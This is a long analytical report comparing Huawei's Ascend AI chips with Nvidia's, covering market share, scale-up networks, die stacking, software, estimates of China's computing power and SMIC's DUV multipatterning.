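Huang wants permission to sell in China, which he said in May 2025 would probably become a $50 billion market within two or three years (Fortune, 2025). If Huawei can already supply the country, refusing export licences costs Nvidia revenue and gains the United States little, so these remarks help his case. The claim that China has enough chips is also hard to believe, because Xu says Huawei can't meet demand even at home, and Huang himself told CNBC that Chinese demand was "quite large".

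Huang had once been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were bringing in computers containing the chips, Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Smuggling on any scale would make little sense if China had all the chips it needed. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), doesn't mention Huawei.

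In June 2025, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that China was at most two years behind in chip design, according to The Japan Times. On 20 June, he said in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025) that Nvidia was "one-and-a-half or two years ahead" of Huawei. He had also spoken of a gap of three to six months, but the White House later explained that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips lagged by one to two years, according to TrendForce.

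Sacks was arguing at the time against strict limits on chip exports to countries other than China, because he thought buyers in those countries would turn to Huawei. That argument is stronger if Huawei is close behind. He still saw good reasons not to sell China the best American chips, and he repeated this in July 2025, as the government was letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei.

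Both men gave their estimates in interviews, without a calculation that others could check. Sacks's two-year figure was also for chip design, and a country can be much further behind in making chips than in designing them.

### Huawei's lead in the Chinese market

Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews reports that he relied on Huawei's own data, and that the company admitted Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

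Other evidence supports him. TrendForce's forecast for 2026, as reported by Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, gives the following shares of China's AI server market:

| Supplier of the chips | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies, including Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
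| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

Huawei would need only three eighths of the Chinese chip companies' 56% to match all the foreign suppliers combined. It probably has much more than three eighths, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power.

Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the export controls, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Washington then held up sales of the H200, and by the time it allowed them, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of its financial year. Huawei took the lead while both governments were keeping Nvidia largely out of the market, so its sales are weak evidence of which chips customers would choose if they could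 buy either.

Huawei's AI chip business is also still much smaller than Nvidia's. Its AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times estimate cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in one quarter of that year.

A protected market does help Huawei catch up, though. It brings in money, steady orders and customers who tell Huawei's engineers what doesn't work. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A company can only raise prices that much when its customers have few alternatives.

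### Many weaker chips in one system

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang argued that with abundant energy China could "gang up more chips", even 7 nm ones. Chips can share AI work because most of it is multiplications that don't depend on each other.

The chips must constantly exchange results, however, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful work. Designers therefore connect a group of chips with their fastest links. Such a group is called a scale-up domain, and slower networks connect one domain to the next. Huawei makes its domains much larger than Nvidia's. These are Epoch AI's figures:

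| System | Chips in one domain | Data each chip can send per second | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB | planned for late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB | 2028 |

CloudMatrix 384 is the best evidence for Huawei's approach. It connects 384 of the older 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025) gives its speed as 300 PFLOPS, which is consistent with 384 chips at about 0.8 PFLOPS each. Like Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, it has a non-blocking network, so every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chip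 it is sending to. Together the 384 chips can send about 154 TB per second, compared with 65 TB per second for the Nvidia rack.

Huawei's SuperPoD would combine 8,192 Ascend 950s at 2 PFLOPS each, reaching about 16,400 PFLOPS at FP4, or about 6.5 times as much as an Nvidia rack of 72 Rubins. But seven of those racks would be slightly faster in total, with 504 processors instead of 8,192. Huawei's advantage therefore depends on how well its network connects the chips.

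Epoch AI has doubts about this because Huawei can't keep the network non-blocking at this size. Huawei groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a block of 1,024 chips, and eight blocks into a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have the shortest and strongest connections. Data sent to a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

The difficulty is clear if you imagine the network cut into two equal halves, with every chip in one half sending data to the other at full speed. In Nvidia's Blackwell rack, 36 chips would send about 32 TB per second across the middle. In a SuperPoD, 4,096 chips would send about 4,100 TB per second, and a non-blocking network would have to carry all of it. The amount a network can actually carry in this test is its bisection bandwidth, which Huawei doesn't publish for the SuperPoD. The 1 TB per second in the table is only the rate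 at which each chip can put data into the network.

The speed of a job therefore depends on which chips handle which parts of it. If each chip sent its messages to random destinations, seven out of eight messages would leave the sender's block of 1,024 chips and cross the top layer. Software has to assign the work so that chips that communicate a lot are close together.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They are divided into many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and run, which helps when the chips are weak. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages in this kind of work are only two bytes long, so how quickly a chip can send and receive messages matters more than how much data the links can carry at once.

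Nvidia's network also slows down when data leaves the 72-chip rack, where the speed available to each chip falls from 900 GB to 100 GB per second. A SuperPoD could match that 100 GB per second even if its network carried only a tenth of its chips' full output between its two halves, and each Ascend needs less data because it calculates more slowly. Huawei's network could therefore be better for jobs that need a few thousand closely connected chips, but Epoch found too few measurements from real workloads to settle the question.

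Larger systems also use more power and fail more often, since they need more switches, ports and optical modules. If a chip and its connections fail once in five years on average, a 72-chip rack would have a failure about every 25 days, while a SuperPoD would have four or five a day. Software can work around failures, but spare parts and interrupted work still cost money. Power is less of a problem for China, which has plenty of electricity.

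Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks the "effective gap is narrowing" because of packaging, optical networks and system design. That may well be true of single systems, but better links get more out of each chip without increasing the number Huawei can make. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 would fill about 183 SuperPoDs if every chip were a 950. Huawei says its new architecture can connect a million processors, which would be two thirds of that year's output. China could use such clusters to give one or two developers a very large computer, but other customers would then have to wait.

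### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to put more transistors on a chip without printing them smaller. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor's circuits between two dies and bonds the dies face to face, so the transistors sit in two layers. Hybrid bonding joins tiny copper pads on each die directly. This provides the many connections that a split circuit needs, far more than the solder bumps used in HBM stacks allow.

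Stacking also shortens wires, because a signal that had to cross the whole die can instead travel a short distance to the other layer. This can make the chip faster, since a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path. Shorter wires need fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost a signal, which saves space and power.

Huawei has started with phones. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. The Kirin 9050 is already in Mate 90 Pro Max phones, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

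The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. By that measure, Huawei's density rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, slightly more than that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. But SMIC has to make the second layer too, so a wafer yields no more transistors than before. LogicFolding can make a chip faster and more efficient, but it doesn't ease a shortage of wafers.

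Huawei expects to reach 292 million transistors per square millimeter by 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which it describes as equal to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers of its current technology could hold at most about 310 million, so the 2031 target may require a third layer or a denser layout. Even if Huawei reaches 400 million, Epoch expects the chip to be worse than a true 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

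The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Huawei plans to practise on three more generations of phone chips first, mainly because of heat and yield. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and stacking puts the heat of two layers into the area of one.

The yield problem depends on whether the manufacturer can test the dies before bonding them. The table shows how many good two-layer chips two wafers would provide if 70% of phone-sized dies work, as in the earlier example. It leaves out any losses from bonding.

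| Size of each die | Single dies that work | Good stacks, dies not tested first | Good stacks, only tested dies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | about 253 | 361 |
| 400 mm² (as in the Ascend 950) | 35% | about 22 | 62 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | about 1 | 11 |

As with dies placed side by side, testing dies before bonding them keeps good ones from being wasted on bad ones. A phone-chip maker that skips the test loses about 30% of its possible output, but a maker of 800 mm² dies would lose nearly all of it. Testing can't fix faulty dies or prevent failures during bonding.

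To test dies before bonding them, the manufacturer has to cut up at least one of the wafers and place the good dies one at a time. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers before cutting, so a good die may land on a bad one. Epoch thinks that LogicFolding depends mainly on wafer-to-wafer machines. If Huawei uses the same method for Ascend, it should expect results closer to the lower numbers in the table, although spare cores would save some chips with small defects.

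Huawei has some advantages here. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in mass production. But memory runs cooler than a processor and tolerates defects better. The phone chip shows that Huawei can fold a small processor and sell it, but folding an AI chip would be much harder. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

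### The faster roadmap

Until LogicFolding reaches Ascend, Huawei has to rely on better designs and larger packages. The speed-up of September 2026 affects only part of the schedule:

| Chip | Plan in September 2025 | Plan or status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | first quarter of 2026 | in mass production since the first quarter |
| 950DT | late 2026 | mass production expected in the second half of 2026 |
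| 960DT | late 2027 | early 2027 |
| 960PR | late 2027 | third quarter of 2027 |
| 970 | late 2028 | 2028 |
| 980 | not included | 2029 |
| 990 | not included | 2030, with LogicFolding |

When Huawei published the original plan, Tom's Hardware doubted that the company could make the chips in quantity and noted that it had not disclosed who would manufacture them or their memory (*Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*, 2025). The 950PR then arrived on time, which makes the new dates more believable. But it is only one chip, and Huawei designed it around memory that is easier to obtain than HBM.

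The change is largest for the 960DT, which Huawei now plans to release about three quarters earlier. The 970 is still due in 2028, so Huawei hasn't yet promised a faster pace beyond its next generation. An earlier launch also doesn't add manufacturing capacity, which Huawei is already short of.

### CANN, CUDA and DeepSeek

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed a customer gets. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools and ready-made code that most AI developers know well. Huawei's less mature equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018.

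Differences in software can matter as much as differences between chips. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Software is a handicap for Huawei today, but better programs could bring it large gains without any improvement in SMIC's chipmaking.

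Huawei is trying to close the software gap. It has made much of CANN open source so that customers can fix and extend it, and it is adapting Ascend to popular tools such as PyTorch. The 950 can also run code in the style CUDA uses, whereas older Ascend chips were hard to program and couldn't run software written for Nvidia. Huawei gave up some of the 950's limited silicon to make this change, which suggests that the old design was losing it many customers.

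HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, says that software was the main obstacle, but that leading AI developers have come to rely less on the special features of Nvidia's CUDA over the past 18 months. HiSilicon has an interest in telling customers this, though Epoch also sees a way for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, to become competitive. Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies kept finding its faults. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei's.

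DeepSeek is the most important of these developers, and its experience shows both Huawei's progress and its remaining shortcomings. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend and failed. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware.

By late 2026 DeepSeek was using Ascend for far more of that work. It planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, about half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. In December it said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published its inference code for these chips, so other companies can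 build on it.

The failed run and the live traffic involve different kinds of work. Training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one fault can stop them all. Running a finished model, called inference, consists of many separate requests that smaller groups of chips can handle. If one group fails, the operator can send its requests to another. Inference is therefore easier to move to new hardware, and it accounts for a large and growing share of chip demand.

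Huang said in the Patel interview that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because developers might start to design their models for Huawei's hardware. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the concern is plausible, since CUDA became dominant in much the same way. DeepSeek's live traffic shows that Ascend is good enough for at least some commercial inference, but The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia's chips for training.

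## Why estimates of the gap differ

One Epoch AI report puts Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2026 at two, four, seven or 25 times, depending on the measure, so people can make the gap look large or small by choosing a measure, without saying anything false. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to measure. The rest is about quantities outsiders can't count directly, such as Huawei's output and the number of foreign chips Chinese companies use.

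### The same year by different yardsticks

The single-chip rows compare the B300 with the 950DT, the version of Huawei's 950 with faster memory. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS.

| Yardstick, 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's lead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years behind | – | – | three to four years | How long ago did Nvidia sell something as good? |
| Peak speed per chip (FP4) | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75× | Which chip calculates faster at best? |
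| Memory bandwidth per chip | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2× | Which chip is faster when fetching data is the slow part? |
| Speed per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS | 3.4× | Which chip gives more calculation for the money? |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none | Which chip moves more data for the money? |
| Chips made | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 3.9× | Who produces more units? |
| Total memory bandwidth | 68 million TB/s | 3.9 million TB/s | about 18× | How much data could the year's chips move? |
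| Total computing power | 23 million H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 26× | How much calculation could the year's chips do? |

The row on total memory bandwidth is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's chip counts and specifications.

A lag in years is a fair measure of how well Huawei's engineers are keeping up, but not of how much slower its chips are. A chip that is four years behind is 16 times slower if the best chips double in speed every year, but only four times slower if they double every two years. Huawei could therefore stay the same number of years behind while the ratio between the chips' speeds grew or shrank.

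The gap in peak speed depends on the number format. At FP8 the B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, according to Cottier and Bye, and the 950 as about half of one, so the gap is five times instead of nearly seven. The bandwidth comparison makes Huawei look closer than it is, because only the 950DT reaches 4 TB/s, and it makes up only about a fifth of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. Half are 950PRs, which reach 1.6 TB/s, a fifth of the B300's bandwidth.

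Both rows on value for money depend on a guess about what Huawei's 950DT costs. The chip has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. If Huawei's recent 60% price rise came on top of that $20,000, the chip would cost $32,000, and Nvidia would offer 5.4 times the speed per dollar and 1.6 times the bandwidth per dollar. At $10,000, Nvidia would offer only 1.7 times the speed per dollar, and Huawei would offer twice the bandwidth per dollar. Huawei would have to charge less than $6,000 to match Nvidia's speed per dollar. The claim that Huawei's chips are equally good value is therefore fragile, and at any likely price they would offer less speed per dollar than Nvidia's.

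Total computing power is the best of these measures for judging how much AI each side can train and run, which is the question behind the export controls. But it only adds up the chips' rated speeds and leaves out software, networks and memory. A Chinese company choosing between an Ascend and a licensed Nvidia chip would care more about value for money and whether it could get enough of either.

### Four things people call "China's chips"

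People who agree on how to measure the gap may still be counting different chips. It is easy to confuse the chips Huawei designs, the chips made entirely in China, the chips sold in China, and the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

The 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 are Huawei designs, but many contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so the chip's two most valuable components came from abroad.

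Epoch AI estimates that about 990,000 of the 2026 chips could use Chinese memory, made up of 750,000 950PRs, which don't use HBM, and 240,000 950DTs. If SMIC makes all their processor dies, these chips add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Counting only the 950DTs, which would use Chinese-made HBM, lowers the share to about 0.5%, a gap of nearly 200 times. The same model therefore supports a gap of 25, 50 or 200 times, depending on how much of a chip has to be made in China. SMIC makes even the chips with the most Chinese content largely on foreign machines.

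Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, lists about 1.2 million from nine companies besides Huawei, almost as many as the 1.25 million Ascends it counts. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, had sold about 470,000. But most of the nine companies' chips are much weaker than Huawei's, and all of them together provide less than a quarter of the computing power of Chinese-designed chips. Some of the counts stop in mid-2025, so the smaller companies' share may be somewhat larger now.

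Sales in China also include foreign chips. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, weakened chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, before Washington banned them in April 2025. That is more than the number of Ascends in ChinaTalk's count, but in H100-equivalents the H20s come to 224,000 and the Ascends to 700,000. The H20 calculates slowly but has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. So whether Nvidia or Huawei had supplied more to China by then depends on the unit of measurement as well as on the definition.

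The computing power that Chinese companies can use is the broadest of the four quantities and the one that matters most for AI development. ChinaTalk estimated it by adding up every source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
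| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About two thirds of the total comes from foreign chips. The total equals 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide, a much larger share than Huawei's output would suggest. The 14% can't be compared directly with the figure of 4% for Huawei relative to Nvidia, because the 14% measures a stock built up over several years and the 4% measures one year's production.

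A companion ChinaTalk article started from demand instead, estimating how much computing Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their numbers until they had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but the second writer admits that it could be partly luck, because both ranges are wide.

ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-designed chips is already out of date. It counted 650,000 910Cs, while Cottier and Bye put sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The extra 257,000 chips alone would add nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents.

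### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000 of these. The two estimates assume similar numbers of chips, and differ mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's powerful Blackwells.

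According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, compared with 16% in ChinaTalk's table. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of the total. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be 25%.

The latest evidence suggests a larger flow. If the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reported by Nanos and colleagues matched the computing per megawatt of those in Colossus 2, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s, or fewer if many were older models. This is slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range, which stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. At the prices alleged in a large smuggling case, that would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents. The trade data cover only one route, so they give a rough minimum, and nobody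 has a firm maximum.

Rented chips are even harder to count, since they never enter China and cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The US government didn't know much more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026.

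The usefulness of these chips is also open to dispute. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection looks weak, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside one data centre, and the engineers who start the run can be anywhere. A reader who commented on the article thought that China's rules on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

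The US has since moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 it began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia were the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips. Days before the announcement, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected tighter rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A licence rule for new exports doesn't remove chips already installed, so the rented share may stop growing before it shrinks.

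Legal imports could move in the opposite direction. A Commerce Department official confirmed in July that H200s had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1, but Nvidia's sales of them have been small so far.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but he also warned Congress against a false sense of security and said China was catching up quickly.

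Three months later, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends for the year, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C, and called the official figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, which is more than 22 for every Ascend by Kessler's figure but fewer than six by the later estimates.

The two higher figures may not be independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' data for other parts of its model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

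Huawei's stock of TSMC dies could explain the whole difference. A 910C contains two processor dies and a 910B contains one, so SemiAnalysis' 805,000 chips would need about 1.46 million dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC. If Kessler counted only chips with dies made in China, Huawei could have made 200,000 of those and another 600,000 with TSMC dies, and both estimates would be right. His phrase "production capacity" fits this reading. The previous year's output, which SemiAnalysis puts at 507,000, also fits, because a total of 200,000 finished chips in 2025 would have meant a fall of more than half.

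But Kessler didn't say in his quoted remarks whether he counted chips with TSMC dies, so this explanation is a guess. A SemiAnalysis forecast is also evidence against it. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had the memory to finish. If that is even roughly correct, 200,000 was too low for Chinese-made dies alone. It is safer to conclude that foreign parts explain how Huawei reached 800,000, but perhaps only some of the error in the official estimate.

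Kessler's figure was too high by the strictest standard, which counts only Ascends with both a Chinese processor and Chinese HBM. Huawei could have made very few of these in 2025, because CXMT had shipped little HBM by September and Huawei relied on stockpiled foreign memory. Depending on the definition, Huawei's output that year was 800,000 chips, perhaps a few hundred thousand, or close to none.

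SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2026 has been less accurate. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends than in 2025, and less than a million, unless it got more foreign memory. Its estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs still looks reasonable compared with Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs. But Huawei also designed the 950PR to use ordinary memory instead of HBM, which SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for leading models, and that chip accounts for half of the 1.5 million Ascends now expected.

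### The view from above Horinger

The satellite estimate that puts Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of Colossus 2 is based on buildings rather than on Huawei's supply of parts. Cottier and Bye counted 81,000 H100-equivalents at the site in November 2026.

One estimate of the site's computing capacity is based on its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The type, size and number of cooling units on each building indicate how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much computing equipment it can run. The estimate excludes one of the site's three zones, where the buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. By this method, the four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of equipment.

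Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that they draw 170 megawatts, after allowing for reports that only about 76% of the area's racks are occupied.

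Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale, and estimated about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The last step therefore relies on a supply model, and the 90% range for the result runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is 13% of the 1.11 million H100-equivalents given in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

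Horinger is a fair choice for China's side of the comparison because Cottier and Bye, after a broad search, found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger's fourth building should raise its capacity to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December, and a fifth should raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 should reach 1.82 million in early 2027.

The two sites also show why electricity is a poor measure of AI computing power. Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and Horinger, with its older Ascends, gets about 480. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. That ratio of little more than two is a poor measure of the AI gap, because the figures include data centres that do no AI work and a megawatt of Ascends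 does much less than a megawatt of Nvidia chips. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15.

Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, which would make its computing power about two and a half times as expensive as that of Colossus 2. However, both sites come out at about $38 million per megawatt, so the cost estimates seem to be based on the power estimates and are not independent evidence about Huawei's prices.

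### What the other kinds of evidence can show

Teardowns are the most direct evidence about where parts come from. If someone opens a 910C and finds a TSMC die, Huawei can't plausibly claim that the chip was all Chinese. But a teardown covers only one or a few units, and a 910C from another batch might have a die from SMIC. Showing that most 910Cs contain foreign parts requires a count of total stocks and shipments.

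How useful a company's statements are depends on what it stands to lose. Nvidia and AMD must report their sales to investors, which is why legal imports have by far the narrowest range in ChinaTalk's table. Huawei publishes specifications and launch dates, which are useful because customers can check them later, but it doesn't publish how many Ascends it makes. Several smaller Chinese designers plan to go public, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to improve the counts. Officials may have better information than any of these sources, but outsiders can't check what a bare figure like Kessler's covers.

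Supply models like Epoch AI's are the only way to estimate Huawei's total output from outside. They are best at setting limits, since a company with memory for a million chips can't ship two million. They are less reliable when a large input is secret. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single case. An error of that size hardly affects a 25-fold gap between Huawei and Nvidia, but it matters a lot for estimating how much computing power Chinese AI companies have.

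## What SMIC can make without EUV lithography

Huawei's output depends on how many working processor dies SMIC can deliver. SMIC prints them with immersion DUV scanners, patterning the finest layers in several steps, and has shipped 7 nm-class chips this way since about 2022. Most observers now accept that the method works, but they disagree about how well it works for large dies and how many wafers a month SMIC can process with it.

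### The optical limit

Chipmakers describe fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. If lines and gaps are equally wide, half the pitch is the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It can't exceed 1 in air, but water under the lens raises it to 1.35 in the best DUV machines. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the resist and the way the light strikes the mask. For evenly spaced lines, k1 can't go below 0.25, and 0.28 is close to the best a factory can do.

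| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.28 | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm | 80 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 11.5 nm | 23 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 14 nm |

EUV users normally work with a higher k1, which makes printing more reliable. At a k1 of 0.4, an ordinary EUV scanner still reaches a pitch of about 33 nm.

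Node names stopped matching real dimensions long ago, so no lines in a "7 nm" chip are actually 7 nm apart. SemiAnalysis' new teardown lab, STEEL, cut open a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, to measure what SMIC prints with N+3, its newest mass-production process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a pitch of 32.5 nm for the tightest wires. A single EUV exposure could print that pitch, but it is far too fine for a single DUV exposure. Higher up in the same chip, where SMIC doesn't need multipatterning, the wires are 80 to 82 nm apart, almost exactly the single-exposure DUV limit in the table.

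### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way past the limit is to divide a layer between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure has a pitch of 80 nm, and together they produce a pitch of 40 nm. The weak point of this method, called litho-etch-litho-etch, is alignment. At a pitch of 40 nm the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, so if the second mask is misaligned by 3 nm, one gap shrinks to 17 nm and the next grows to 23 nm.

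Self-aligned double patterning uses a thin film to set the spacing, so it needs only one exposure for the lines:

1. The scanner prints ridges at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching machine trims each ridge to a width of 20 nm.
2. A deposition machine covers everything with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down until the film has gone from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them. The film on the side walls survives because it is much deeper when the etch comes from above.
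4. A second etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls of film, called spacers, remain for every ridge, 40 nm apart.
5. The etching machine uses the spacers as a stencil and cuts their pattern into the layer underneath.

For quadruple patterning, the factory treats the spacers as new ridges and repeats the deposition and etching steps, which gives four lines for each one the scanner printed. In principle, this gets DUV down to a pitch of 20 nm.

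SMIC uses both double and quadruple patterning in N+3. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, it forms the fins, the upright strips of silicon in each transistor, by printing ridges 128 nm apart and dividing that spacing by four, to 32 nm. The tightest wires also need quadruple patterning, because double patterning would have to start with ridges 65 nm apart, and printing those would require a k1 of 0.23, below the physical limit. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are just loose enough for double patterning.

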